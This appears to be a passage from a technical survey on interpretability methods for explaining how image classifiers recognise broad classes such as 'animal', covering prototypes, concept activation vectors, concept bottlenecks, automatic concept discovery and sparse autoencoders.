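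The neural network was also flawed, because for "aeroplane" it sometimes relied on the padding that made the pictures square, which was plain blue when the photograph showed sky. Researchers had missed this when they looked at maps for all 20 classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested the method on a case where the answer was known, by colouring half the handwritten zeros in a collection red and leaving all other digits white. The maps for "0" separated into two clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

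But the maps show only where in the picture the evidence is. Two of the four horse clusters reflected the same source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A network that recognised every animal by its eyes might likewise seem to have many strategies, because a giraffe's eyes are near the top of the picture and a crocodile's are near the waterline.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues avoid this in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) by grouping images according to the concepts that led to each decision. They treat each unit in a layer as one concept, though the method also works with other directions in the layer's activity. Relevance propagation gives every image a list of numbers, ν, for how much each concept contributed to the label, wherever it appeared in the picture. The program then describes the lists for a class as a mixture of clouds:

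p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each N is a normal distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and each λ is that distribution's share of the images. The centres are the prototypes. The method illustrates each prototype with the training photograph closest to it and with image patches that show its most relevant concepts. The prototypes for "hen" separated brown, white and black hens, and those for "tiger cat" included one for the tigers that ImageNet mislabels as tiger cats.

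One test resembles the problem of explaining a broad class. Dreyer and colleagues pooled eight ImageNet classes from one family, such as eight snakes or eight primates, and fitted eight prototypes to the pool. They then assigned new photographs to the most likely prototype and checked how often it matched the photograph's class. Across three networks, it matched 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 25% to 42% when they clustered the concepts' activation instead of their relevance. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Relevance apparently filters out much of what doesn't matter to the decision. But these networks had learned the narrow labels and so could already distinguish the subgroups, which a network trained only on "snake" might not do.

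### What a division can leave out

One unit that Nguyen and colleagues examined responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. A picture of each would be accurate, but a viewer would still have to work out what the four have in common. Nguyen and colleagues suggest it is "something underwater". They tried two other methods to find out whether the unit detects this single feature or several separate ones, but the results were inconclusive.

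An explanation that divides a class into subgroups is seriously flawed if it leaves out a common feature that the classifier relies on. Suppose a network recognises animals by a crude face pattern, and an explanation presents cats, owls and fish as three groups. A viewer may learn to look for fur, feathers and scales, and then wrongly expect the network to label a fur coat as an animal and to miss a frog. Adding a group for frogs corrects only the mistake about frogs. Showing the same photographs as a single set might have worked better, because the face pattern would stand out.

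If the classifier has separate detectors, as Yang and colleagues' network probably had for aeroplanes and dogs, an explanation that divides the class into groups leaves nothing out. Separate groups are then better than a single set because they discourage viewers from looking for a common feature that doesn't exist.

Overlapping features fall between these cases. A network might label both a fox and a lizard as animals partly because of their eyes, but viewers who see them in separate groups may not notice the shared feature. Lists of concepts can reveal it. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* compares prototypes of different classes and finds that a network relied equally on an "eye" concept for hens and roosters, but more on red for roosters. The network used a scaly texture for both goldfish and house finches, along with orange for the goldfish and a concept of animals on branches for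 the finch.

A concept that mattered in every group would be a good candidate for what unites a broad class. It would still need testing, because these numbers were calculated from the scores for labels such as "hen" and "goldfish". To explain "animal", the program would have to start from the score for "animal". Researchers could then remove the concept, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, and see whether the network still applies the label. They could also test the network on kinds of animal that were not in its training data.

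### Explaining each level of a hierarchy

Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, built a network with prototypes for the broad class itself. One part of the network chooses among broad classes, such as animal, vehicle and weapon, and another chooses among kinds of vehicle. Each part has eight prototypes for every class it can choose, and each prototype corresponds to a small patch of a training photograph. The network chooses a class at each level by how closely parts of a new image match that level's prototypes. The "vehicle" prototypes only have to distinguish vehicles from other broad classes, such as animals, and the "ambulance" prototypes only ambulances from other vehicles.

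One vehicle prototype responded to wheels on both pickups and sports cars. When the network classified a photograph of a forklift, a kind of vehicle missing from its training photographs, a wheel was the strongest evidence for the label "vehicle". Dividing vehicles into pickups, sports cars and ambulances would have missed this shared feature. But the training doesn't require a prototype to apply to more than one subclass. A patch of lettering from an ambulance could also serve as a vehicle prototype if it distinguished ambulances from animals. Hase and colleagues found that the patches most similar to a prototype came from the right class 79% of the time on new photographs, but this doesn't show how many of the vehicle prototypes apply to several kinds of vehicle.

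The network learned 15 ImageNet classes. It chose the right broad class for 93.6% of new photographs of these kinds and 62.2% of photographs of unfamiliar kinds, where guessing would give about 17%. An ordinary VGG-16 scored 92.8% and 62.3%. The prototypes made the decisions easier to inspect without making the network better or worse at recognising new kinds. The fall from 94% to 62% suggests that both networks used criteria that were partly common to a broad class and partly specific to the kinds they had learned. For example, a network whose training photographs included assault rifles classified only 53% of revolvers as weapons.

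Another approach takes the hierarchy from the network. *NBDT* (2020), short for neural-backed decision trees, groups classes whose weights in the last layer are similar, then replaces that layer with a series of choices between groups. It represents each group by the average of its members' weights. An image can therefore score well for a group because it has something the whole group shares or because it closely resembles one member.

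*NBDT* names a group with the closest WordNet term that covers all its members, such as "mammal" for dogs and cats. But the network may have grouped them on some other basis. For example, it might group fish with boats because both appear against water, which no WordNet term for a kind of object would express. *NBDT* therefore checks a name by running images of unfamiliar classes through the decision between branches and counting how many take the expected one. If elephants go to "animal" and buses to "vehicle", the name predicts how the network sorts new classes. This check tests which classes the group extends to, but it doesn't identify the criterion, since the network could have sorted the elephants by their legs, their skin or the grass around them.

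The trees can be about 1% more accurate than the original network on familiar classes and up to 16% more accurate on unfamiliar ones. These gains require extra training that puts most weight on the early, broad choices, so the tree explains a modified network. Trees can also shorten explanations. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) uses a tenth as many prototypes as an earlier method without a tree, but it covers bird species and car models, which are much less varied than animals.

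Elisha and colleagues separate the levels without changing the network. To answer "Why car?" for a photograph of a sports car, they highlight the areas that contribute to the sum of the network's scores for all the classes in a group called "car". When a broad label is made by merging narrow answers, this sum is close to the rule that assigns the label. To answer "Why car and not truck?", they use the difference between the sums for the two groups. The groups come from WordNet, and each contains at least five classes.

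Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by blacking out the highlighted pixels, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measuring how far the probabilities of the group's classes fell. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best of five highlighting methods scored 46.2 and the worst 27.6. The best method scored 5.4 on questions such as "Why sports car and not other cars?", and they conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This comparison is unreliable because the two scores have different formulas. The published formula for groups averages the fall over all the classes in the group. Since probabilities add up to one, that average can't exceed 20 percentage points for five classes, so the 46.2 must be on some other scale.

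Each map explains only one photograph, so it can't show whether the label "car" depends on the same features in limousines and jeeps. A program could cluster many such maps, as spectral relevance analysis does, and the clusters would reflect reasons for the label "car" instead of "limousine".

### Choosing the number of groups

Anyone who divides a class has to decide how many groups to use. Nguyen and colleagues set the number at ten by hand and call finding the true number an open question. The user also chooses the number in Dreyer and colleagues' method and in MMD-critic.

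Spectral relevance analysis offers a partial rule. It links each map to similar maps and calculates a series of numbers called eigenvalues from the links. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups have weak links between them, so researchers look for a large jump in the series. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues read this structure by hand. A clear jump shows that the maps differ, but the reasons behind them may be the same, as with the two clusters for one source tag.

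An explanation with too few groups leaves out some of the network's strategies. With one prototype for "fireboat", Dreyer and colleagues' method showed only boats spraying water, and boats without a spray appeared only with more prototypes. Photographs of cats sitting in cartons, which the network recognised as "carton" partly because of the cats, also got their own prototype only when the number of prototypes increased.

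Dividing a class into too many groups produces near-duplicates. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking "Baby"*, compare groups in a way that can help find them. They divided each class of CIFAR-100 into five clusters by the activity its photographs produced in a network. They combined photographs from two clusters into mosaics of four and measured which cluster received more of the highlighting for the class. Babies seen from the front received more than babies in profile, who received more than babies lying further away in bed. Two clusters of trains, however, looked alike and received about equal amounts. Two different strategies can be equally strong, so equal highlighting doesn't prove duplication, but together with the similar appearance it suggests that one cluster would have been enough.

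Very small groups are another warning sign. One cluster of aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 contained only three photographs, all very similar to those in other clusters. But some small groups are real. Santos and colleagues found that the clusters with the weakest highlighting tended to have few counterparts among the training photographs. Merging every rare group into a larger one could therefore hide the cases that the network handles worst.

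Prototypes that depend on the sample are also suspect. Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to different parts of the data and found that the prototypes varied more as their number increased, although using more made it easier to match new photographs to the right group. They then switched off the concepts that ranked highest in the nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Using more prototypes improved the ranking of the top tenth of concepts, but made no significant difference when they went on to switch off all the concepts. A few general prototypes may therefore be enough to show roughly which concepts a class depends on, but predicting the label of an unusual photograph may take many more.

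## Tests of explanations by concepts that people choose

When a program divides "animal" into groups, viewers still have to work out what the photographs in each group have in common. Another approach avoids this by starting from a property that people already have in mind, such as fur, and measuring whether it affects the label the classifier gives.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether fur matters to "animal", a researcher collects pictures that show fur and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of one layer. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in some of the original experiments.

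A program then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the activity from the fur pictures.

Next, the program takes photographs of animals one at a time and calculates how fast the score for "animal" would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in the direction v. This rate is a directional derivative:

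S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for photograph x, and h is the calculation by which the rest of the network turns that activity into a score for "animal". The gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes with each number in the layer. If S(x) is positive, a little more "fur" would raise the score. The result for the whole class is the share of photographs for which this is so:

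TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the concept's scores with the scores of directions learned only from random pictures, whose average is often close to 0.5.

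In the original tests on two widely used networks, red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and arms for "dumbbell". The concept "female" mattered for "apron", a bias the networks had picked up from their training photographs. To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results, but all these classes are much narrower than "animal".

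### What a class-wide score can hide

Suppose a researcher tests "fur" on 1,000 photographs of animals and gets these results:

| Group | Photographs | "Fur" raises the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 500 | 480 | 0.96 |
| Birds | 300 | 15 | 0.05 |
| Fish | 200 | 5 | 0.025 |
| All animals | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |

The class-wide score for fur is close to the average for random directions, so the test would reject fur as irrelevant, although fur matters for nearly every mammal. Feathers would score even lower, at about 0.3, if they raised the classifier's output for almost all the birds and almost nothing else. That score would look like evidence that feathers count against the label.

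The class-wide score also depends on the mix of photographs. If there were 800 mammals, 120 birds and 80 fish, and the shares within each group stayed the same, the score would be 0.78. Fur would then seem important, even though the network hadn't changed.

The solution is to calculate a separate score for each group. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already calculated S(x) for every photograph. The groups can come from existing labels or from the clustering methods that find prototypes. A high score in only one group suggests that the criterion differs between subclasses, while a concept with a high score in every group could be a shared feature.

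But a high score in every group doesn't prove this, because S(x) measures what more fur would do, whether or not the photograph shows any. If a network simply adds up evidence from fur, feathers and scales, more fur raises the score even for a trout. All three concepts would then score 1.00 in every group, even though the animals share none of them. Researchers therefore also need to check which photographs show the concept. Kim and colleagues also use the concept activation vector to rank images by how closely the network's activity matches the concept, which can help here. If trout rank near the bottom for fur but still get the label, the network must recognise them by something else.

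The choice of layer matters too. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if the class score is just a weighted sum of the layer's activations, S(x) is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. At the layer just before the output of Jérémie and Perrinet's retrained animal detector, for example, fur would seem to matter as much for trout as for bears. Splitting the TCAV score by kind of animal would show no differences there, so researchers would have to use an earlier layer.

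### Whether a direction matches its name

A direction learned from pictures of fur may represent more than fur. Nicolson and colleagues showed this problem, which they call entanglement, with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. In one version, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. More likely, the direction for "red" also represented triangles.

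The same mistake is easy to make with broad classes. Pictures of fur mostly show mammals, while random pictures often show no animal. The direction that separates them might therefore represent "mammal" or even "animal" rather than fur, and reporting that it raises the score for "animal" would then be circular. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing a concept with related ones, such as stripes with dots and mesh. For fur, a researcher could compare furry animals with feathered and scaly ones, or fur coats with leather ones, so that both sets contain the same number of animals.

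The comparison pictures can also introduce errors. Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects skin cancer, using concepts that dermatologists look for. With random comparison pictures, the linear classifiers for these concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when experts had marked the comparison pictures as lacking the concept. But the directions for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often resembled each other more than they resembled those for unrelated concepts, perhaps because they had the same comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores. They recommend checking that directions are related as expected, for example that "feathers" is closer to "wings" than to "fur".

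Scores can also differ between layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer but not in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues measured consistency across layers on a scale from 0, when a concept helps in half the layers and hurts in the other half, to 1, when it helps in all of them or hurts in all of them. The average was 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes, but 14% of the consistency scores were 0.5 or lower. They prove that directions in two layers can have exactly the same effect only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and they recommend testing several layers instead of abandoning the method.

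A more basic limitation is that researchers can only test concepts they think of. They don't need a word for the concept, because TCAV defines it with pictures. For instance, a researcher could test curvature by comparing curved texforms with boxy ones, but would first have to suspect that curvature matters, unless a program can discover concepts inside the network.

### Explanations that allow "or"

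Splitting the TCAV score gives a separate result for each group, whereas a formula such as "fur or feathers or scales" covers all the groups at once. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) generated such formulas automatically, though for single units rather than whole classes. They studied a network that recognises scenes, using pictures in which people had marked the areas covered by 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours.

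For each unit, the program marks the areas where its activity is in the top 0.5%. It then looks for the formula that describes those areas best, as measured by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. There are about 224 million ways to join three of the 1,105 concepts with "or" alone, so the program can't check every formula. It uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with "and", "or" or "not" and another concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. This search can miss the best formula if that formula's first few terms score badly. Later methods, such as those in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations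 for Neurons* (2025), save time by estimating how well each candidate could score and skipping those that cannot score high enough.

Longer formulas fitted better, but not very well. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

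A formula like this could be an explanation or just a list. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. For 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were clearly related, as with the sports grounds. For another 28, the words seemed unrelated but the pictures had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that detects vertical rails, which had no label in the pictures. An odd list can therefore indicate a simple criterion that the vocabulary has no word for. "Fur or feathers or scales" might likewise describe a network that responds to fine, repetitive texture.

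Testing a unit on an object that isn't on the list can help show whether it detects a shared feature or only the listed objects. A detector of vertical rails should also respond to a picket fence, but a unit that combines detectors for cradles, buses and fire escapes should not. New cases also guard against formulas that fit only because the program tried so many. Mu and Andreas ran a related test by altering pictures according to the formulas. One unit that contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the network's label changed to "grotto".

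The same measure could apply to a whole class by counting photographs instead of areas. Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs "animal", and fur appears in 480 of them and in 20 other photographs, mostly of coats. The IoU of "fur" is 480/1,020, or 0.47. Adding "or feathers" also covers 290 birds and 10 pillows, which raises the IoU to 770/1,030, or 0.75. Adding "or scales" also covers 190 fish and 20 snakeskin bags, which raises it to 960/1,050, or 0.91. Each term only has to cover part of the class, so the formula can include fur even though fur looked irrelevant in the class-wide TCAV score.

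A formula that names all 398 of ImageNet's animal classes might score even higher, and it would be correct if the network had a detector for each class. But it would not help anyone predict the label for other kinds of animal. A short formula with a high IoU is more useful, though it may be wrong about the cause. If nearly all the animals also have eyes, "eyes" might score just as well as "fur or feathers or scales". Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. Their method also needs pictures with marked concepts, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method works mainly for convolutional networks.

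### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can also build a network that has to use concepts people understand. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in an image, then calculates the label from those estimates, usually as a weighted sum whose weights show how much each concept counts. People can correct a wrong estimate and see whether the label changes. Earlier versions needed training images with labelled concepts and were usually less accurate than ordinary networks. Newer ones can use CLIP to estimate how strongly a concept is present from the image and the concept's name.

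Weighted sums can express many of the rules that a broad class might need. For example, eight weights of one and a threshold of three fully express the rule "any three of eight features". The rule "fur, feathers or scales" needs three weights of one and a threshold of one.

Some rules can't be expressed by adding up feature weights and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose that fur with legs is enough for "animal", and so are feathers with a beak, but fur with feathers is not enough, and neither are legs with a beak. The two sufficient pairs use each of the four features once, as do the two insufficient pairs, so both sets have the same total weight. If both sufficient pairs reach the threshold, at least one of the insufficient pairs must reach it too.

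A hierarchy of concepts can solve this. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses one list of concepts for the whole image, which may include class names such as "Arctic fox", and another for local details, such as parts of the animal or the background. The whole-image concepts determine which local ones are allowed. A model could then count a beak as evidence only if the image looks like a bird. But if the whole-image concepts are species names, the explanation of "animal" becomes a long list of species, each with its own details. Broader names, such as "bird" and "fish", would keep the list short.

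Most people who want an explanation already have a classifier, and a new bottleneck model would not explain that classifier. Researchers therefore also fit a weighted sum of concepts to the existing network's scores. These weights only approximate what the network does and can be seriously misleading.

### How irrelevant concepts distort the scores

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, tested such approximations with lists of animals and fruits. The lists served only as distractors, so the experiments don't show how networks recognise animals or fruit. In one experiment, a small network distinguished cars from aeroplanes. The researchers began with 12 relevant concepts and added up to 50 animals, such as lions and giraffes. As the list grew, two methods based on CLIP ranked the relevant concepts lower. In another experiment,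 a network separated red and green pictures from blue and white ones, and they added fruits such as apricots and durians to the list of colours. The distractors affected their own method, U-ACE, much less in both experiments.

Chance accounts for much of this. Each irrelevant concept gets a small random weight, so adding more of them makes it more likely that at least one will outweigh a relevant concept. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the relevant concept outweighs all of them 82% of the time when there are ten, but only 36% of the time when there are 50.

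In another test, Piratla and colleagues took the network that separated red and green from blue and white, and supplied only the phrases "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green" as concepts. Each phrase names one colour from each side, so none of them helps to predict the label and all the weights should be zero. One method gave a weight of −75.4 to "red or blue" and 21.9 to "blue or red", which mean the same thing. It is evidently safer to measure red and blue separately and combine them afterwards, as Mu and Andreas do.

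U-ACE estimates how uncertain the measurement of each concept is and penalises weights on the uncertain ones. It gave all four phrases a weight of 0.1 or less. It was also the most stable method when Piratla and colleagues explained a scene classifier with two different collections of pictures. Its importance scores, which ranged from 0 to 1, changed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 and 0.33 for the two CLIP-based methods and 0.41 for TCAV. The comparison is unfair to TCAV because the researchers applied it to the last layer before the output, where it can only give 0 or 1. A method that used people's own labels for the concepts also changed by 0.41, so differences between the collections, rather than errors in detecting concepts, must cause part of the instability.

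These problems are probably worse for broad classes. A list of candidate concepts for "animal" has to include fins, shells and antennae, which are irrelevant to most of the photographs. U-ACE also gives almost no weight to concepts that are rare or missing in the pictures. This prevents it from reporting irrelevant concepts as important, but it could also hide the features a network uses to recognise rarely pictured animals such as jellyfish. Scoring each group of animals separately would help here too.

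Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, had already shown how much the choice of pictures matters. They used two collections of pictures to name the concepts that 123 units of a scene classifier respond to, and 60 of the units got very different names. One unit was labeled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. They advise using pictures similar to the network's training data.

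Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" listed toilets, showers and bathtubs, each of which was harder to detect than a bathroom. They argue that a correct explanation can only use concepts that are easy to learn. This is a sensible precaution, but a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable label. If three independent cues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A broad class such as "animal", with many partial cues, may well be easier to recognise than any one of them. Adding more concepts doesn't solve the problem either, because people struggle to use long lists.

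### Asking a model for one rule per class

Models that handle both images and language can write the concepts themselves. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4. Each model saw one or five labelled photographs per class, for two to four classes, then classified a new photograph. In one version of the task, it also had to write if-then rules about visible features and name the rule that the new photograph satisfied. It had to try to produce "only one rule per class", and the rules could contain "and" and "or".

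The models were right 92.3% of the time when they wrote these rules and 93.8% when they gave only a label. Accuracy fell to 90.1% when they wrote the rules in formal logic. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Of the four kinds of explanation tested, the if-then rules got the highest average grades both for being specific (4.14) and for using features that distinguish the class from the alternatives (3.91). Across all four kinds, the grade for distinguishing features fell from 3.86 with two classes to 3.40 with four.

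The classes were flower species, pet breeds, textures, and the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, such as "bird" and "truck". None was as broad as "animal". With at most five photographs per class, a model's rule for "animal" would be based on only a few kinds of animal and might leave out the rest.

The grades also don't show whether a model follows its own rule, since it might recognise a goldfish from its earlier training and then write a plausible rule about fins. The grader saw only the new photograph, the possible labels and the model's answer, so it could not check whether the rule predicted the model's other answers. People could test this by trying to predict the model's answers from only its rule for "animal" and new photographs of, say, a sea anemone, a fur coat and a robot dog.

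## Tests of explanations by concepts found inside the network

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Several other methods search a network's activity for recurring patterns, which people then interpret. With a broad class, such a search might find a feature that all the members share, or only features of particular subclasses.

### Concepts from pieces of photographs

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE. ACE takes photographs of one class and divides each into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, which range from whole objects to patches of texture. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the activity the segment produces in a late layer, and groups segments with similar activity. Each group is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

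Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 photographs of each. For "police van", the lettering and tyres mattered but the asphalt did not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, probably because jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected. When the researchers removed the five most important concepts from new photographs, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously got right.

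ACE could easily miss parts of a broad class because it discards image pieces that resemble few others, to keep each group coherent. This sensibly removes a patch of grass that appears in one photograph of a police van. But it might also remove fins from a set of animal photographs, since 50 photographs drawn evenly from ImageNet's 398 animal classes would include only about two wild fish.

In another experiment, they pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labeled more than 80% of these images correctly, so it evidently didn't need the pieces to be arranged correctly to recognize those classes. Pasting only fur, only feathers or only scales could similarly show whether any one of them is enough for the label "animal".

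ACE assigns each piece to a single group, although a piece may show both fur and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow for such mixtures. Their method takes images that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It puts the crops' activity in a table, A, with one row per crop, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ UWᵀ

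Each column of W is a concept, represented as a pattern of activity, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. For "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that appeared to be the engine, the blade, tree trunks, vegetation, human heads and jeans.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, passes the altered activity through the rest of the network, and records how the class score, Y, varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

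Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except *i*)] / Var(Y)

CRAFT measures a concept's importance as the share of the variation in the classifier's score that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. It only scales down concepts that a picture contains, so it credits fur only in pictures with fur, whereas TCAV can credit fur even for the label of a trout.

Ranking concepts by Sobol index also predicted the effect of adding or removing them better than ranking by TCAV score did. *FACE* (2025), which introduces a competing method, found that ACE's concepts reflected the network's behaviour much less faithfully than those from CRAFT and similar methods.

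CRAFT can divide a concept that is hard to understand into sub-concepts. It takes the tenth of the crops that contain the most of the concept and repeats the analysis in an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer features. When Fel and colleagues showed people a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, people thought it fitted the sub-concept better about three-quarters of the time. Following this preference could be a mistake with a broad class, because the network may group different animals using a concept that mixes paws, claws and fins.

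### How much of the class the concepts explain

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for this. They reduce each image to numbers that record how strongly its parts match each concept. A small additional network tries to rebuild the layer's activity from these numbers alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. The score is then:

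completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

It is 1 if the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy and 0 if they do no better than guessing.

For a broad class, the useful information is how quickly completeness rises as concepts are added. In the earlier example, fur appears in 480 of 1,000 animal photographs and in 20 other pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 other pictures in total and the network labels everything correctly. Someone who knew only which pictures showed fur could label 480 animals and 980 other pictures correctly, or 73%, which gives a completeness of 0.46. Adding feathers raises it to 0.74, and adding scales raises it to 0.91. If a single concept had reached 0.91, the criterion could be simple, however varied the animals, but if it took 100 concepts, the criterion would probably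 be closer to a list.

The overall completeness score can hide a missing subclass, just as a class-wide TCAV score can. Here the score is 0.74, and nearly all the unexplained animals are fish. Yeh and colleagues also define completeness for each class separately, and calculating it for each kind of animal would reveal the missing subclass.

High completeness doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts. For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no label, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the main term of the score depends only on how often the concept occurs and how lopsided the network's answers are on images with the concept and on images without it. Grass could therefore score well simply because it tends to appear with animals. A high score can also be uninformative, because the direction that a network's last layer uses to detect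 animals would have a completeness of about 1 but only restate the label.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a network that distinguishes 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They searched for concepts across all 50 kinds at once, instead of one class at a time as ACE does, and obtained 53 after removing near-duplicates. Several concepts applied to more than one kind. An oval head with large, round, black eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels, and a more rectangular head mattered for bobcats, lions, antelopes and gorillas. A grass texture mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. These concepts helped the network tell animals apart, so they may not be the ones that separate animals from everything else. But the results show that a search can find features that several kinds share, including background features, without anyone listing them first.

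### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far look for a fairly small number of concepts. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands, and it doesn't need to know which label they should explain. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activity, v, into a long list of numbers, z, most of them zero. Each number is the activation of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in the layer's activity. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, v̂. In the simplest version, training minimises:

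‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which are never negative, multiplied by a constant λ that sets their weight. The second term makes the autoencoder reconstruct each image from a few features instead of many slightly active ones. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing. Some versions drop the second term and instead limit the number of active features, for example to 20.

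Features found by sparse autoencoders are much easier to interpret than a network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP's activity and calculated a "monosemanticity score" for each feature. This is the average similarity between the images that activate the feature, with strongly activating images counting for more. Among CLIP's own units, the best score was 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best features of the largest autoencoders scored 1.00. One high-scoring feature responded to close-up pictures of koalas. When people saw the top images for two features and picked the set that looked more focused on one thing, they chose the set from the higher-scoring feature 79% of the time.

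But this score tends to be low for features that cover a broad class. Suppose two pictures of the same kind of animal have a similarity of 0.9 and two pictures of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. A feature that responds only to koalas would score 0.9. One that responds equally to ten kinds of animal would score about 0.18, because nine out of ten pairs would show different kinds. A perfect "animal" feature would therefore get a low score, as would a unit that responds to mobile phones and rulers. The score can identify good narrow features but can't distinguish a good broad feature from one that responds to unrelated things.

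### How an "animal" feature can miss the dogs

Neither term of the training objective rewards a feature for covering a whole class, and the second can discourage it. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph of a dog produces their sum. The autoencoder can reconstruct this sum exactly by activating an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature at 1 each, which adds 2λ to the objective. It can also do so with a single "dog" feature that points midway between the two directions, at an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "animal" feature no longer responds to dogs.

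Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this problem in language models and called it feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the result as "animal-except-dog" plus "dog". Chanin and colleagues first produced it in a small artificial example with four features, which the autoencoder recovered perfectly when all four occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

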